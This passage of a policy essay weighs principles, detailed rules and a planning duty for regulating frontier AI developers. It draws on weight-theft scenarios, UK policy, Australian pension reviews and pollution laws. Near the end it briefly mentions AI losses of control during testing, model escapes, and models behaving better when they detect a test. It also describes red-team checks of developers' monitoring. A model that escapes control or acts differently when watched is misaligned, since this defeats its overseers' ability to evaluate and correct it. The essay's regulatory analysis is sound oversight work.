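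A management-based duty and a principle can give opposite answers, although *From Principles to Rules* notes that some scholars treat "management-based" as another name for "principles-based". A developer with excellent security but no written plan for it complies with a principle that models must be secure, but breaks the trustee-style duty. A developer that writes a careful plan and follows it may have complied with the duty even if thieves still get in.

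### Three ways to protect a model's weights

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants to steal the weights of A's best model. A legislature could respond with a principle:

> A frontier developer must protect the weights of its models against theft.

It could write a detailed rule:

> A frontier developer must encrypt every stored copy of its models' weights, give no more than 50 named employees access to them, and let no more than 100 gigabytes of data a day leave any system that holds them.

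Or it could use a trustee-style duty:

> A frontier developer's safety strategy must identify who might try to steal its model weights, and how. It must state what the developer will do to prevent this, which obvious alternatives the developer has rejected, and why. The developer must follow the strategy and review it every six months and after any attempted theft.

The rule limits outgoing data because weights are large files. If A's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, a thief who has broken into the system needs at least 20 days to copy them out, which gives A's security staff time to notice. If A then builds a model that is nearly as good but takes up only 200 gigabytes, the thief needs two days, and the rule loses most of its value even though A still complies with it.

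The rule also works badly for B, because encrypting its own copy of the weights does not protect them once B has published them. Read literally, the rule might even forbid publication, because downloads would take far more than 100 gigabytes a day out of B's systems. A legislature may have good reasons to restrict open weights, but it should not do so by accident in a rule about theft.

The principle avoids both problems. It applies to A's smaller model without amendment, and publishing your own weights is not theft. But it gives A's engineers very little guidance. A might spend $5 million on security when the regulator thinks $50 million is necessary, and neither may learn who is right until a case reaches court. Even a theft would not settle who was right, since a determined intelligence service might get past very good security.

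Under the trustee-style duty, A itself might choose the 100-gigabyte limit because it knows how large its files are. If an engineer switches the limit off for a week to speed up a project, that is a breach, provable from the network logs, even if nobody has stolen anything. When A builds the smaller model, it should reduce the limit to about 10 gigabytes at its next review, so that a thief would again need 20 days.

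But A could have set its original limit at 1,000 gigabytes, which would let a thief finish in two days. To prevent that, the law has to require reasonable care as well as a strategy, and the regulator needs someone who can explain to a judge why 1,000 is too high.

| | Principle | Detailed rule | Trustee-style duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Low until guidance or a court explains it | High | High on what the developer promised, low on whether that was enough |
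| Cost | Cheap to write, expensive to apply | Expensive to write and update, cheap to apply | Cheap to write; developers pay for the planning and the regulator has to read each plan |
| Adaptability | High | Low, because somebody has to amend it | High if developers review their strategies honestly |
| Expertise the regulator needs | Enough to judge each developer's security | Enough to design security for every developer in advance | A little to check compliance, a lot to judge adequacy |
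| Ease of enforcement | Hard | Easy | Easy against a broken promise, hard against a weak one |

*From Principles to Rules* would make security requirements moderately specific. It accepts that good security depends on the details of each system and that attacks on AI systems are still poorly understood. But governments know a lot about protecting secrets from foreign states, and some of that knowledge is classified, so the state may, unusually, know things that the developer doesn't.

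The best law for this risk would therefore combine a few rules with the duty. Government security experts could require basic measures such as encryption for all unpublished weights, and each developer could cover the rest in its own strategy.

### Starting with principles and moving towards rules

*From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that regulators should decide separately how specific to make each requirement. The decision should depend on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows how to reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, who has the knowledge to fill in the details, and who can update them quickly.

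The paper applies these questions to nine safety practices the UK government described in 2023. It finds that requirements for several of them could already be fairly specific, including what developers report about their models, how outsiders report ordinary software faults, and how developers label AI-generated material. It recommends keeping requirements for testing dangerous abilities broad because the methods were still "more art than science". The best way to draw out a model's hidden abilities can differ between models, and the developer's employees usually know the most about it.

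The paper therefore recommends starting mainly with principles, such as keeping risk to an acceptable level, and adding more rules as good practice emerges. In the meantime, regulators would need to supervise developers closely and build their own expertise quickly. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Before releasing a system, developers might also have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

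This advice depends on seven assumptions, and the paper says that more rules might be better if people reject any of them. In short, they are that:

- the risks are poorly understood and changing
- many safety practices are immature
- developers are best placed to improve them
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest
- regulators lack expertise and information
- regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules
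- developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

The assumption that developers can cope with legal uncertainty still seems safe. A company earning $47 billion a year can afford good lawyers, although a young company with one dangerous model might find it harder.

The trustee-style duty depends most on regulators being better at judging practices than at writing rules. This is plausible, because a person can notice that a bridge has no railings without being able to design one. But judging a company's practices is easier than proving that judgment in court, as APRA found when it lost *Kelaher*.

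The difference in incentives doesn't clearly support either principles or rules, as the paper admits. A developer that can't be trusted to interpret a principle honestly may also look for ways around a rule, so both approaches need close supervision.

American nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction, starting with specific rules and relying more on principles from the 1990s. The early rules did not prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island in 1979, and critics also considered them too burdensome. Because the military had developed nuclear technology, the government initially knew more about it than industry did, an advantage that AI regulators lack. This history is a reason not to assume that a mature system of AI regulation will consist mostly of rules.

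The trustee-style duty could be one way to follow the paper's advice. One of the nine practices is a written policy much like the safety frameworks developers already publish. The paper recommends that companies write these policies at first, with regulators overseeing them. The trustee-style duty would add compulsory reviews and penalties.

### What Britain has done

The UK has mostly regulated AI where people use it, through the regulators that already supervise each industry. A medical regulator can deal with an AI tool for diagnosing cancer, for example, but no regulator is in charge of how a company develops a frontier model.

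*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy with proposals for its future, argues for a new regulator that would supervise frontier developers under three broad requirements. Developers would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, take measures to prevent theft of their models, and give relevant information to regulators, users and companies that build on their models. The regulator would have expert staff, enforcement powers and the freedom to adapt its rules.

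A common objection is that the law should regulate uses of AI instead of the technology. Ritchie and colleagues reply that many industries have rules at several stages. Aircraft manufacturers must build safe planes, airlines must maintain them, and pilots must fly them competently. A frontier developer can also do things its customers can't, such as change the training data or teach the model to refuse dangerous requests.

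Ritchie and colleagues take more seriously the possibility that a developer would leave the UK market rather than comply with its rules, because the EU's larger market gives companies a stronger reason to stay. They therefore want British law to build on what developers already do, and to match international commitments and the EU's requirements.

According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), 16 companies pledged at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul to assess risks throughout a system's life, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay within them, and establish what to do if a model exceeded them. Making these pledges binding would create a duty very close to the trustee-style one, but without a legal test of whether the thresholds were good enough.

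The government was reportedly planning to do this in September 2024. The Tony Blair Institute supported a principles-based approach and wanted expert bodies to settle most of the technical details. But it warned that some of the voluntary pledges would be hard to turn into legal requirements. For example, a developer can easily promise to keep risk below an intolerable level, but a court would need some way to measure that risk.

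No such law has followed. Labour won the 2024 election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but a government update on AI in September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a post addressed to a future Labour government under Andy Burnham, Ritchie notes that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, cannot make a developer cooperate or fix a problem. Ritchie considers the institute excellent at detecting danger but argues that the UK still needs ways to limit the harm.

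Ritchie wants to enforce the Seoul commitments through a new regulator. The regulator could ask a few developers to make their models harder to misuse, instead of asking thousands of businesses that use the models and can't change them. The institute would stay separate and face strict limits on what it could tell the regulator, because otherwise developers might stop telling the institute about problems. The Tony Blair Institute also opposes turning the institute into a regulator, for similar reasons.

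A trustee-style duty would suit Britain fairly well. The companies have already accepted most of what it would require, so they would have less reason to leave, and the government has technical experts who could help a regulator understand the strategies. But if keeping the institute separate means that the people who know most about a model can't tell the regulator what they have found, the regulator will have to hire or train more experts of its own.

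### British banks and the problem of trust

Around 2008, British financial regulation relied heavily on principles. One principle required firms to treat their customers fairly, and regulators expected firms to show that fair treatment was central to their business. Julia Black, a British scholar of regulation, wrote in 2008 that this approach can create trust between regulators and firms but also needs that trust to work.

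A bank that expects the regulator to punish honest mistakes will ask for detailed guidance on every decision, and that guidance will gradually turn the principle into a rulebook. If the regulator trusts the bank too much, it may not notice that the bank has interpreted "fair" to suit itself.

Ritchie now uses the period before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. Britain's light regulation of its banks looked good for growth until the banks turned out to have taken unsustainable risks. This counts against a proposal to regulate AI through principles, but it doesn't show that principles caused the crisis, since American financial regulation had more detailed rules and large American banks failed too. A more modest lesson is that a regulator that relies on principles has to supervise companies closely, even when business is good and close supervision is unpopular.

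Trust between governments and AI developers is not especially high currently, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests. The trustee-style duty would depend somewhat less on trust than a bare principle does. A would have to write down in advance what it thinks reasonable security means, and the regulator could object before any theft occurred. A would also know that the regulator could not later deny having seen the plan. But the regulator would still have to trust A to report its test results honestly, or send someone to check.

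### What each approach does best

Principles are most useful for dangers that nobody has thought of. Detailed rules written a year before the Hugging Face attack would probably not have covered isolated agents sending each other messages, and OpenAI might not have mentioned it in a safety strategy either. But a principle that developers must prevent their models from attacking other people's systems would have covered the incident.

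Detailed rules are better at protecting careful companies from careless competitors. Suppose company A's strategy requires three months of safety tests before each release, while a rival's requires three weeks. The rival can reach customers first with every new model, so A has a reason to shorten its tests at the next review. A rule requiring every company to test for three months would remove the rival's head start.

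Rules are also harder to bend under political pressure. A minister who wants a popular company left alone can easily suggest that its security was "reasonable in the circumstances", but would find it much harder to explain away a test result over a published limit. A government that expects its regulator to be weak might therefore prefer a few crude rules to an excellent principle.

A trustee-style duty works better than principles or detailed rules when the developer knows much more than the state and nobody yet knows enough to write a good rule. It makes the developer investigate the risk and choose precautions before the launch date gets too close, and it leaves a record of what the developer knew and which alternatives it rejected. A principle might encourage a sensible developer to keep such a record, but it would give a careless one little reason to.

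### Using all three

The duty needs to be combined with general principles and detailed rules, as it is in pension law. Without a general principle of reasonable care, a developer could comply by keeping an inadequate promise, such as the promise to run a one-afternoon hacking test. Fixed rules prevent developers from reopening settled questions in every strategy, such as whether to encrypt unpublished weights or how quickly to report an attack.

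It is less obvious that principles and rules need the duty. A capable regulator enforcing a general duty of care could ask developers for their plans anyway, and would treat a missing plan as evidence of carelessness. Under such a regulator, the trustee-style duty might add only a clearer penalty for failing to plan. It would add much more where the regulator is new and has few experts, because missing plans and broken promises are the easiest breaches to prove.

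The duty could also make it cheaper to write good rules. Suppose the regulator reads ten strategies and finds that eight developers already limit how much data can leave the systems holding their weights. It can ask the eight what limits they chose and whether these caused any problems, and set a minimum for everyone. If this reduced the cost of writing the security rules from $20 million to $5 million, writing and applying them would cost $50 million over five years even if they were rewritten every year, compared with $102 million for the principle alone.

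Copying rules from existing practice is somewhat risky because the regulator might make a common but poor practice look official. The regulator should therefore also use advice from independent researchers and government security experts, and be free to require something that no developer does yet.

Rules also tend to outlast their usefulness, since officials may worry that repealing them would leave a gap. The statute could make each technical rule expire after two years unless the regulator renews it. If the 100-gigabyte limit expired, A would still have to protect its weights with reasonable care and follow the limit set in its own strategy. The regulator could therefore let an outdated rule expire without leaving the weights unprotected.

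## Whether the duty would become a box-ticking exercise

Developer A could write a strategy, follow it and review it every six months without making its models any safer. Companies in other industries have treated similar duties as box-ticking. But some planning laws have changed what companies do, and comparing the successes with the failures can help in drafting a duty for AI.

### How a plan turns into paperwork

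BP's plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses, which do not live there, among the animals that a spill might harm. The plan, which a federal regulator approved in 2009, also named a wildlife expert who had died in 2005. These mistakes attracted attention only after BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in April 2010, killing 11 people and releasing millions of barrels of oil. Members of Congress then found that several other oil companies had nearly identical plans from the same consultant, and that some of those plans also listed walruses.

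Everyone involved had a reason to copy. The consultant could sell a plan that was mostly written already, the companies got a document the regulator was known to accept, and the regulator could approve it quickly because it looked familiar. If one frontier developer's strategy gets through without objections, the others will want to copy its wording. That does little harm if the wording describes a good test that suits them all. But it would be dangerous for Developer B, which publishes its weights, to copy Developer A's plan for cutting off criminal customers, because B can't cut off people who have already downloaded the weights.

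Penalties can make this worse, because companies respond by bringing in lawyers to make sure they never break a promise. Suppose A's safety engineers write, "Twelve specialists will attack the model for three weeks before each release." A lawyer points out that one of the twelve might fall ill, and changes the sentence to "We will conduct appropriate testing before release." A can hardly breach the new version, but it no longer specifies what the engineers should do.

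People can also complete every step of a safety analysis while assuming they already know the answer. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems, the company responsible for its design, had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident. The people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had been flying for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without having read BAE's reports. An AI developer could easily make the same assumption about a new model if its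 earlier models had caused no disasters.

Courts sometimes accept paperwork as evidence of compliance too. Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist, studied how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination without defining it in detail, so employers set up equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures to show that they were complying. Edelman called these "symbolic structures" because an employer could have them whether or not it treated people fairly. In 2011, she and four colleagues published a study of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges became more willing over that period to treat such structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. In an AI case, a judge who can't tell whether a company's test for biological weapons is any good might rely on the existence of its biosecurity committee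 instead.

Auditors face the same temptation. Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in 1997 that auditors who can't check what matters often check the system for managing it instead, and organisations then get good at building systems that are easy to audit. Montagnani and Passador use Power's phrase "rituals of verification" to describe what the EU AI Act might produce in boardrooms, with documents replacing judgment. They think courts should keep deferring to directors only where they have used their own judgment. A court considering A's strategy could apply the same idea by asking what the board wanted to know about the test results before it approved the release.

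### How to recognise it

A strategy's length reveals little. Developer B's rule about practice networks is one line long, while BP's plan ran to more than 500 pages.

An inspector would learn more by looking for decisions that the strategy changed. If A has delayed a release or hired a monitoring team because of something it found under its strategy, the strategy is having some effect. If A has held ten reviews and found its existing plans fine every time, either A is extraordinarily well run or the reviews are not thorough. The inspector could also ask the engineers who run the tests what the strategy requires of them. If they have never read it, they are probably not following it.

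It is harder to find out whether the law itself makes a difference. Researchers need to compare companies under the duty with similar companies outside it, or at least compare the same companies before and after it applied. They also need to measure outcomes such as pollution, accidents or retirees' incomes, rather than documents, and few studies do both.

### The retirement strategies after three years

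APRA and ASIC have reviewed three times how Australian pension trustees carry out the retirement income covenant, the closest model for the trustee-style duty.

APRA and ASIC's *Implementation of the retirement income covenant* (2023) examined the strategies of 15 trustees, whose funds held about half of the accounts and savings of members aged 45 and over. The regulators also met each trustee. All 15 had a strategy, as the law required, but all lacked data that the regulators considered critical to making it effective. Some divided their members into groups but didn't adapt the strategy to the groups. One thought it didn't need to understand its members because many of them probably had financial advisers.

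The trustees often measured success in ways that did not show whether retired members were better off. Some tracked their market share or how many members stayed with the fund, but these figures can improve even while retirees are too worried to spend their savings. Only one trustee measured whether members' income was suitable throughout retirement.

In their review, APRA and ASIC found an overall "lack of progress and insufficient urgency". A few weeks later, APRA's deputy chair, Margaret Cole, said the regulator "cannot be confident" that trustees were implementing the covenant adequately (Dew, 2023, *No fund or trustee has 'fully cracked' the RIC*). Some in the industry called the review flawed (Garaca Djurdjevic, 2023, *Industry leaders dispute regulators' critique of RIC implementation*). It did come early, and the regulators themselves noted that some trustees might have settled their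 business plans for the year before the first strategies were due.

APRA and ASIC's two follow-ups, *Pulse check on retirement income covenant implementation* (2024) and *2025 Pulse Check on retirement income covenant implementation* (2025), covered more trustees but relied on what the trustees wrote about themselves.

| | 2023 review | 2024 follow-up | 2025 follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustees | 15 | 48 | 39 of the 44 invited |
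| Method | Regulators examined strategies and met trustees | Voluntary survey | Voluntary survey |
| Understanding members | 12 admitted gaps in their data; 4 had concrete plans to fill them | Over 80 per cent were giving priority to better data | 97 per cent reported improvement; 15 per cent rated their understanding above "good" |
| Measuring results | One measured whether income was suitable throughout retirement | One in eight used outcome measures in all three of the regulators' main categories | 21 per cent had no targets or measures for how well they helped members balance the covenant's objectives |

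After the criticism, trustees gathered more data, and by 2025 a majority said they had strengthened oversight of their strategies with specific measures and scorecards. But APRA and ASIC described a widening gap between trustees that were trying to improve retirement and those focused on "mere compliance". The covenant's main purpose was to get people to make better use of their savings. Although trustees reported that members were paying more attention to retirement, the regulators saw no consistent change in behaviour, particularly in how much retirees withdrew. About a fifth of trustees still offered no guidance on withdrawing more than the legal minimum.

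This evidence has serious limits. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened without the covenant. The follow-ups also relied on self-assessment, and a trustee that treats its strategy as a formality will presumably also give the expected answers in a survey.

The 2024 follow-up shows another way a regulator can encourage copying. The 2023 review had listed examples of good measures, and APRA and ASIC then counted how many trustees had adopted them. Nine trustees mentioned none of the examples, although three of these had measures of their own. If a regulator counts how many trustees adopt its examples, the easiest way to look diligent is to copy them. An AI regulator should instead ask each developer why its measures suit its models.

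The three reports mention letters to particular trustees and closer supervision, but no penalties for a weak strategy. The covenant therefore shows what happens when a regulator reads strategies and criticizes them. This seems to improve the process more than the results. Nobody yet knows whether the threat of a lawsuit would work better.

Regulators that do impose penalties may start with the breaches that are easiest to prove. In 2023 Britain's Pensions Regulator fined the trustee of ExxonMobil's British pension plan £5,000 for failing to publish its climate report on time.

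### Plans that reduced pollution

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws requiring plants to review how they used toxic chemicals and to set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared just over 31,000 plants, some of which had to plan and some of which did not. Releases of toxic chemicals fell further at the plants that had to plan, and these plants were also more likely to change their production so that they created less waste in the first place. The estimate usually quoted from the study is a reduction of about 30 per cent, which faded after roughly six years.

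This is the best evidence that a duty to plan can work even if the state doesn't judge the plans. It may not carry over well to AI, though, because planning could save the factories money. A manager who studies the production line may find that the plant is wasting expensive solvent, and then the plan pays for itself. An AI developer may instead discover that it should delay a launch by three months. Some AI safeguards do pay for themselves, since banks and hospitals prefer secure products, but many of the important ones probably don't. Penalties and an adequacy standard would have to motivate developers the way lower production costs motivated the factories.

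The reason the effect faded also matters. Plants may have run out of easy savings, which would be less of a problem for AI because each new model brings new problems to find. But the planning may also have become routine, with managers resubmitting last year's plan with a new date. A developer reviewing its strategy every six months would reach its twelfth review in the time the pollution effect took to fade. The regulator might reasonably require new reviewers every few years.

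In a working paper, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, Bui and Kapon (2011) studied a wider range of state pollution programmes at nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years. The programmes included technical advice, education, grants and awards, as well as fees for filing reports and penalties for not filing them. Together they cut the average plant's yearly releases by 11 to 15 per cent.

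The fees and penalties changed releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. If AI developers respond in the same way, penalties will improve what inspectors can check in a log, such as who has access to a model's weights, but do much less about dangerous abilities that nobody knows how to measure. Technical advice helped only with chemicals that other laws did not already regulate directly. By analogy, a planning duty would add the least where good detailed rules already exist.

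The precise percentages make these findings look more secure than they are. Bui and Kapon point out that two studies of a federal scheme to cut 17 chemicals found that it worked, while two others found that it didn't. About half of all reported toxic releases, by weight, also came under the Clean Air Act, so a researcher can easily credit a planning programme with an improvement that the Act caused. Plants also report their own releases, so some of the apparent improvement could come from changes in how they report.

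Evidence is also limited in the wider literature. *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (2009) quotes an earlier review that found the clearest and strongest effects where planning was compulsory, but notes that there is little evidence. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* concludes that systematic research is lacking on which types of regulation work and when. A legislature that adopts the trustee-style duty would be making an informed guess, as it would if it chose principles or detailed rules.

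### What AI developers have written so far

The safety frameworks that developers already publish show what they include when they can choose the contents. In December 2025, METR checked twelve of these frameworks to see which common elements each contained.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
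| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Levels of dangerous ability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for not releasing a model | 9 |
| When or how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies had a process for updating their frameworks, which commits them to very little. Fewer said what would make them stop, and only seven committed to testing in a way that would not underestimate the model. That last commitment may matter most, because someone who tests a model half-heartedly can sincerely report that it seemed harmless.

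The count includes an element even if the company worded it weakly. Under Amazon's framework, the development team will apply "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a critical threshold. xAI's framework outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". It would be hard to prove that Amazon had broken its promise and impossible to prove that xAI had, because xAI only said it might use them. A regulator enforcing the trustee-style duty should send back any strategy that uses "may" where it needs "will".

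SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the frameworks of twelve companies in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52 per cent. This suggests that, whatever the danger of templates, developers currently copy too few of each other's good ideas. But SaferAI graded only the documents, and a company can be safer or more dangerous than its document suggests.

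Another group of researchers scored 16 companies on how well they had kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. The average was a little over 50 per cent, and OpenAI came first with 83 per cent. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. However, the researchers could use only public evidence, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. Outsiders can't tell whether a company that discloses nothing is neglecting its security, which is a good reason to give a regulator the power to inspect.

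SB 53 has made some of these promises enforceable, but there is still little evidence about its effects. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and "mirror industrial practice", while more demanding bills failed. Developers may therefore be able to comply largely by continuing what they already did, so high compliance would not show that the law had changed anything. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the Act provides "disclosure of intent" where safety requires verified compliance. That judgment comes from comparing the Act with a set of principles, so it is a prediction about developers' conduct, not a finding.

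Anthropic published a framework specifically for SB 53 in December 2025, separate from its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. Having two documents can be reasonable, since a legal filing has to cover the points in the statute and a company may want to explain its wider thinking elsewhere. But it would also let a developer keep its firmest promises in the document it can't be penalised for breaking. Under a trustee-style duty, each developer should have to include all its public safety commitments in the legal strategy or explain why it has left any out.

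There is also some evidence that these frameworks affect decisions. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" in cybersecurity, when it could more easily have chosen a lower rating if its framework had been pure paperwork. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, which it would have had little reason to do if it regarded the promise as meaningless. Neither example shows how the companies would have behaved without a framework, and no published study appears to have measured whether any AI law has made models safer.

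### What keeps a plan from becoming paperwork

The cases of pensions, pollution and accidents suggest several features that a statute could use to discourage box-ticking, though the evidence for some is much better than for others.

The evidence is strongest for using inspectors who understand the work. Bui and Kapon's finding about monitoring suggests that a penalty works only where somebody can check compliance. BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico mentioned walruses, which don't live there, and anyone who knew the Gulf and read the plan properly would have noticed. But expertise isn't enough by itself. QinetiQ's many qualified engineers missed mistakes in reports because they hadn't read them. An AI regulator should give its inspectors time to rerun some of A's tests, and should not reward them for the number of strategies they approve.

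*Checks against outcomes.* In 2021, the first year of APRA's performance test for standard Australian pension products, 13 of 76 failed. By 2023 only one did, partly because weak products had closed or merged with others. This is a much clearer change than any in the reviews of retirement strategies, and it came from a test of results. Critics complain that the test also encourages trustees to stay close to APRA's benchmark even when a different investment would serve members better. A fixed safety test for AI would probably have both effects, so the regulator should keep some of its tests secret and replace them often.

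The evidence for an adequacy test is mixed. The pollution laws worked for several years without one. BP's regulator had the power to reject a bad plan and didn't use it, and Australian trustees wrote weak retirement strategies although they already owed a general duty of care. The case for an adequacy test in AI therefore depends more on the developer's incentives than on past results. Without one, A's one-afternoon hacking test would still be lawful.

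The evidence for published reasons is modest. In the 2023 review, trustees with a short public summary generally also had a short, high-level strategy, so an outsider could often recognise a thin strategy from the summary, though this pattern was among only 15 trustees. Publication also does nothing if nobody reads the document. It worked better with GPT-5.3-Codex because the Midas Project was reading what was published. A regulator could encourage people to read the strategies by publishing them all in one place, with the changes marked.

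A personal sign-off achieves little on its own. Several people approved the Nimrod's safety case, and many of the Australian trustees had put a senior executive in charge of a strategy that still had no good measure of success. Giving someone real responsibility may work better. In a 2006 study of diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces, the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly found that making particular people responsible for progress led to broader increases in the share of women and Black managers than training did. Hiring is very different from AI safety, but the finding suggests giving A's safety officer staff and authority as well as requiring a signature.

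A legislature can't be confident that these features would work together, because no study has tested the combination. It could learn more by building a comparison into the law. For example, the regulator could send inspectors to a randomly chosen half of the developers in the first year and to the rest in the second. The result would be rough with only ten developers, but better than a survey in which companies rate themselves.

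### When there are no disasters to count

Checking outcomes seems to fail for catastrophes, where it matters most. A regulator can measure a pension fund's returns every year and a factory's waste in pounds, but a frontier developer may never have a catastrophe, however bad its strategy is. If a developer goes five years without one, the regulator can't tell whether it was careful or lucky. Critics can reasonably argue that this leaves the regulator with only paperwork to check.

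Near-misses, such as OpenAI's repeated losses of control during testing, provide part of an answer because they happen far more often than disasters. Suppose A has 80 such incidents a year and 1 in 500 turns into a disaster, which means about one disaster every six years. A regulator that counted only disasters would have a 20 per cent chance of seeing none in ten years. If A halved the risk, that chance would rise only to 45 per cent, so ten years without a disaster would be weak evidence that A had improved. But if A cut its incidents from 80 to 40 a year, the regulator could see the improvement within a year, since luck alone would rarely change the annual count by more than about 20.

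Counting incidents helps prevent disasters only if the two have the same causes. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, managers were visiting the rig to celebrate seven years without an injury that kept someone off work. The crew had become good at preventing falls and crushed fingers, but these have little to do with what makes a well blow out. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by counting rude chatbot answers. It should count model escapes, stolen credentials and failed safeguards, and ask what stopped each incident from becoming worse.

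It also needs honest reports. If every incident brings a penalty, people will report fewer incidents, whether or not fewer occur. American aviation has dealt with this since the 1970s by letting pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't punish them, and by giving them some protection from the aviation regulator's penalties. An AI statute could similarly protect employees who report near-misses and punish developers that hide them. The regulator should also compare a sample of the reports with A's own logs.

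Red-team tests, in which people deliberately attack a model or its safeguards, produce evidence before an accident happens. The regulator could test A's monitoring without warning the staff who do it. Suppose A promises in its strategy to catch nine out of ten accounts that probe other people's networks. The regulator opens 50 accounts and uses them as a criminal would, but attacks only networks it owns. If A is keeping its promise, it should catch about 45 and would almost never catch fewer than 38. If it catches 30, the regulator has good evidence that the monitoring doesn't work as promised.

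These tests have limits too, because a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested, and the testers may not think of the trick a real attacker will use. The regulator can therefore be fairly sure that a safeguard is bad if it fails, but less sure that it is good if it passes, since it has only withstood the attacks the testers tried.

The objection is strongest for dangers that can't be safely tested or observed on a small scale. Letting a novice try to make a dangerous pathogen with a model's help would be unsafe, so developers use substitute tests. According to METR, for example, Anthropic ran trials measuring how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, and also tested how well the model could automate work on acquiring a pathogen. A good result in a planning exercise may not show whether someone could do the laboratory work, and there will be few near-misses to use in correcting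 the estimate. The regulator would have to rely mostly on expert judgment of the developer's reasoning, and this is the situation in which an impressive document is most likely to be mistaken for evidence that a model is safe. A firm rule against releasing a model that fails an agreed test would be especially useful here, because the developer couldn't avoid it by writing a persuasive document.
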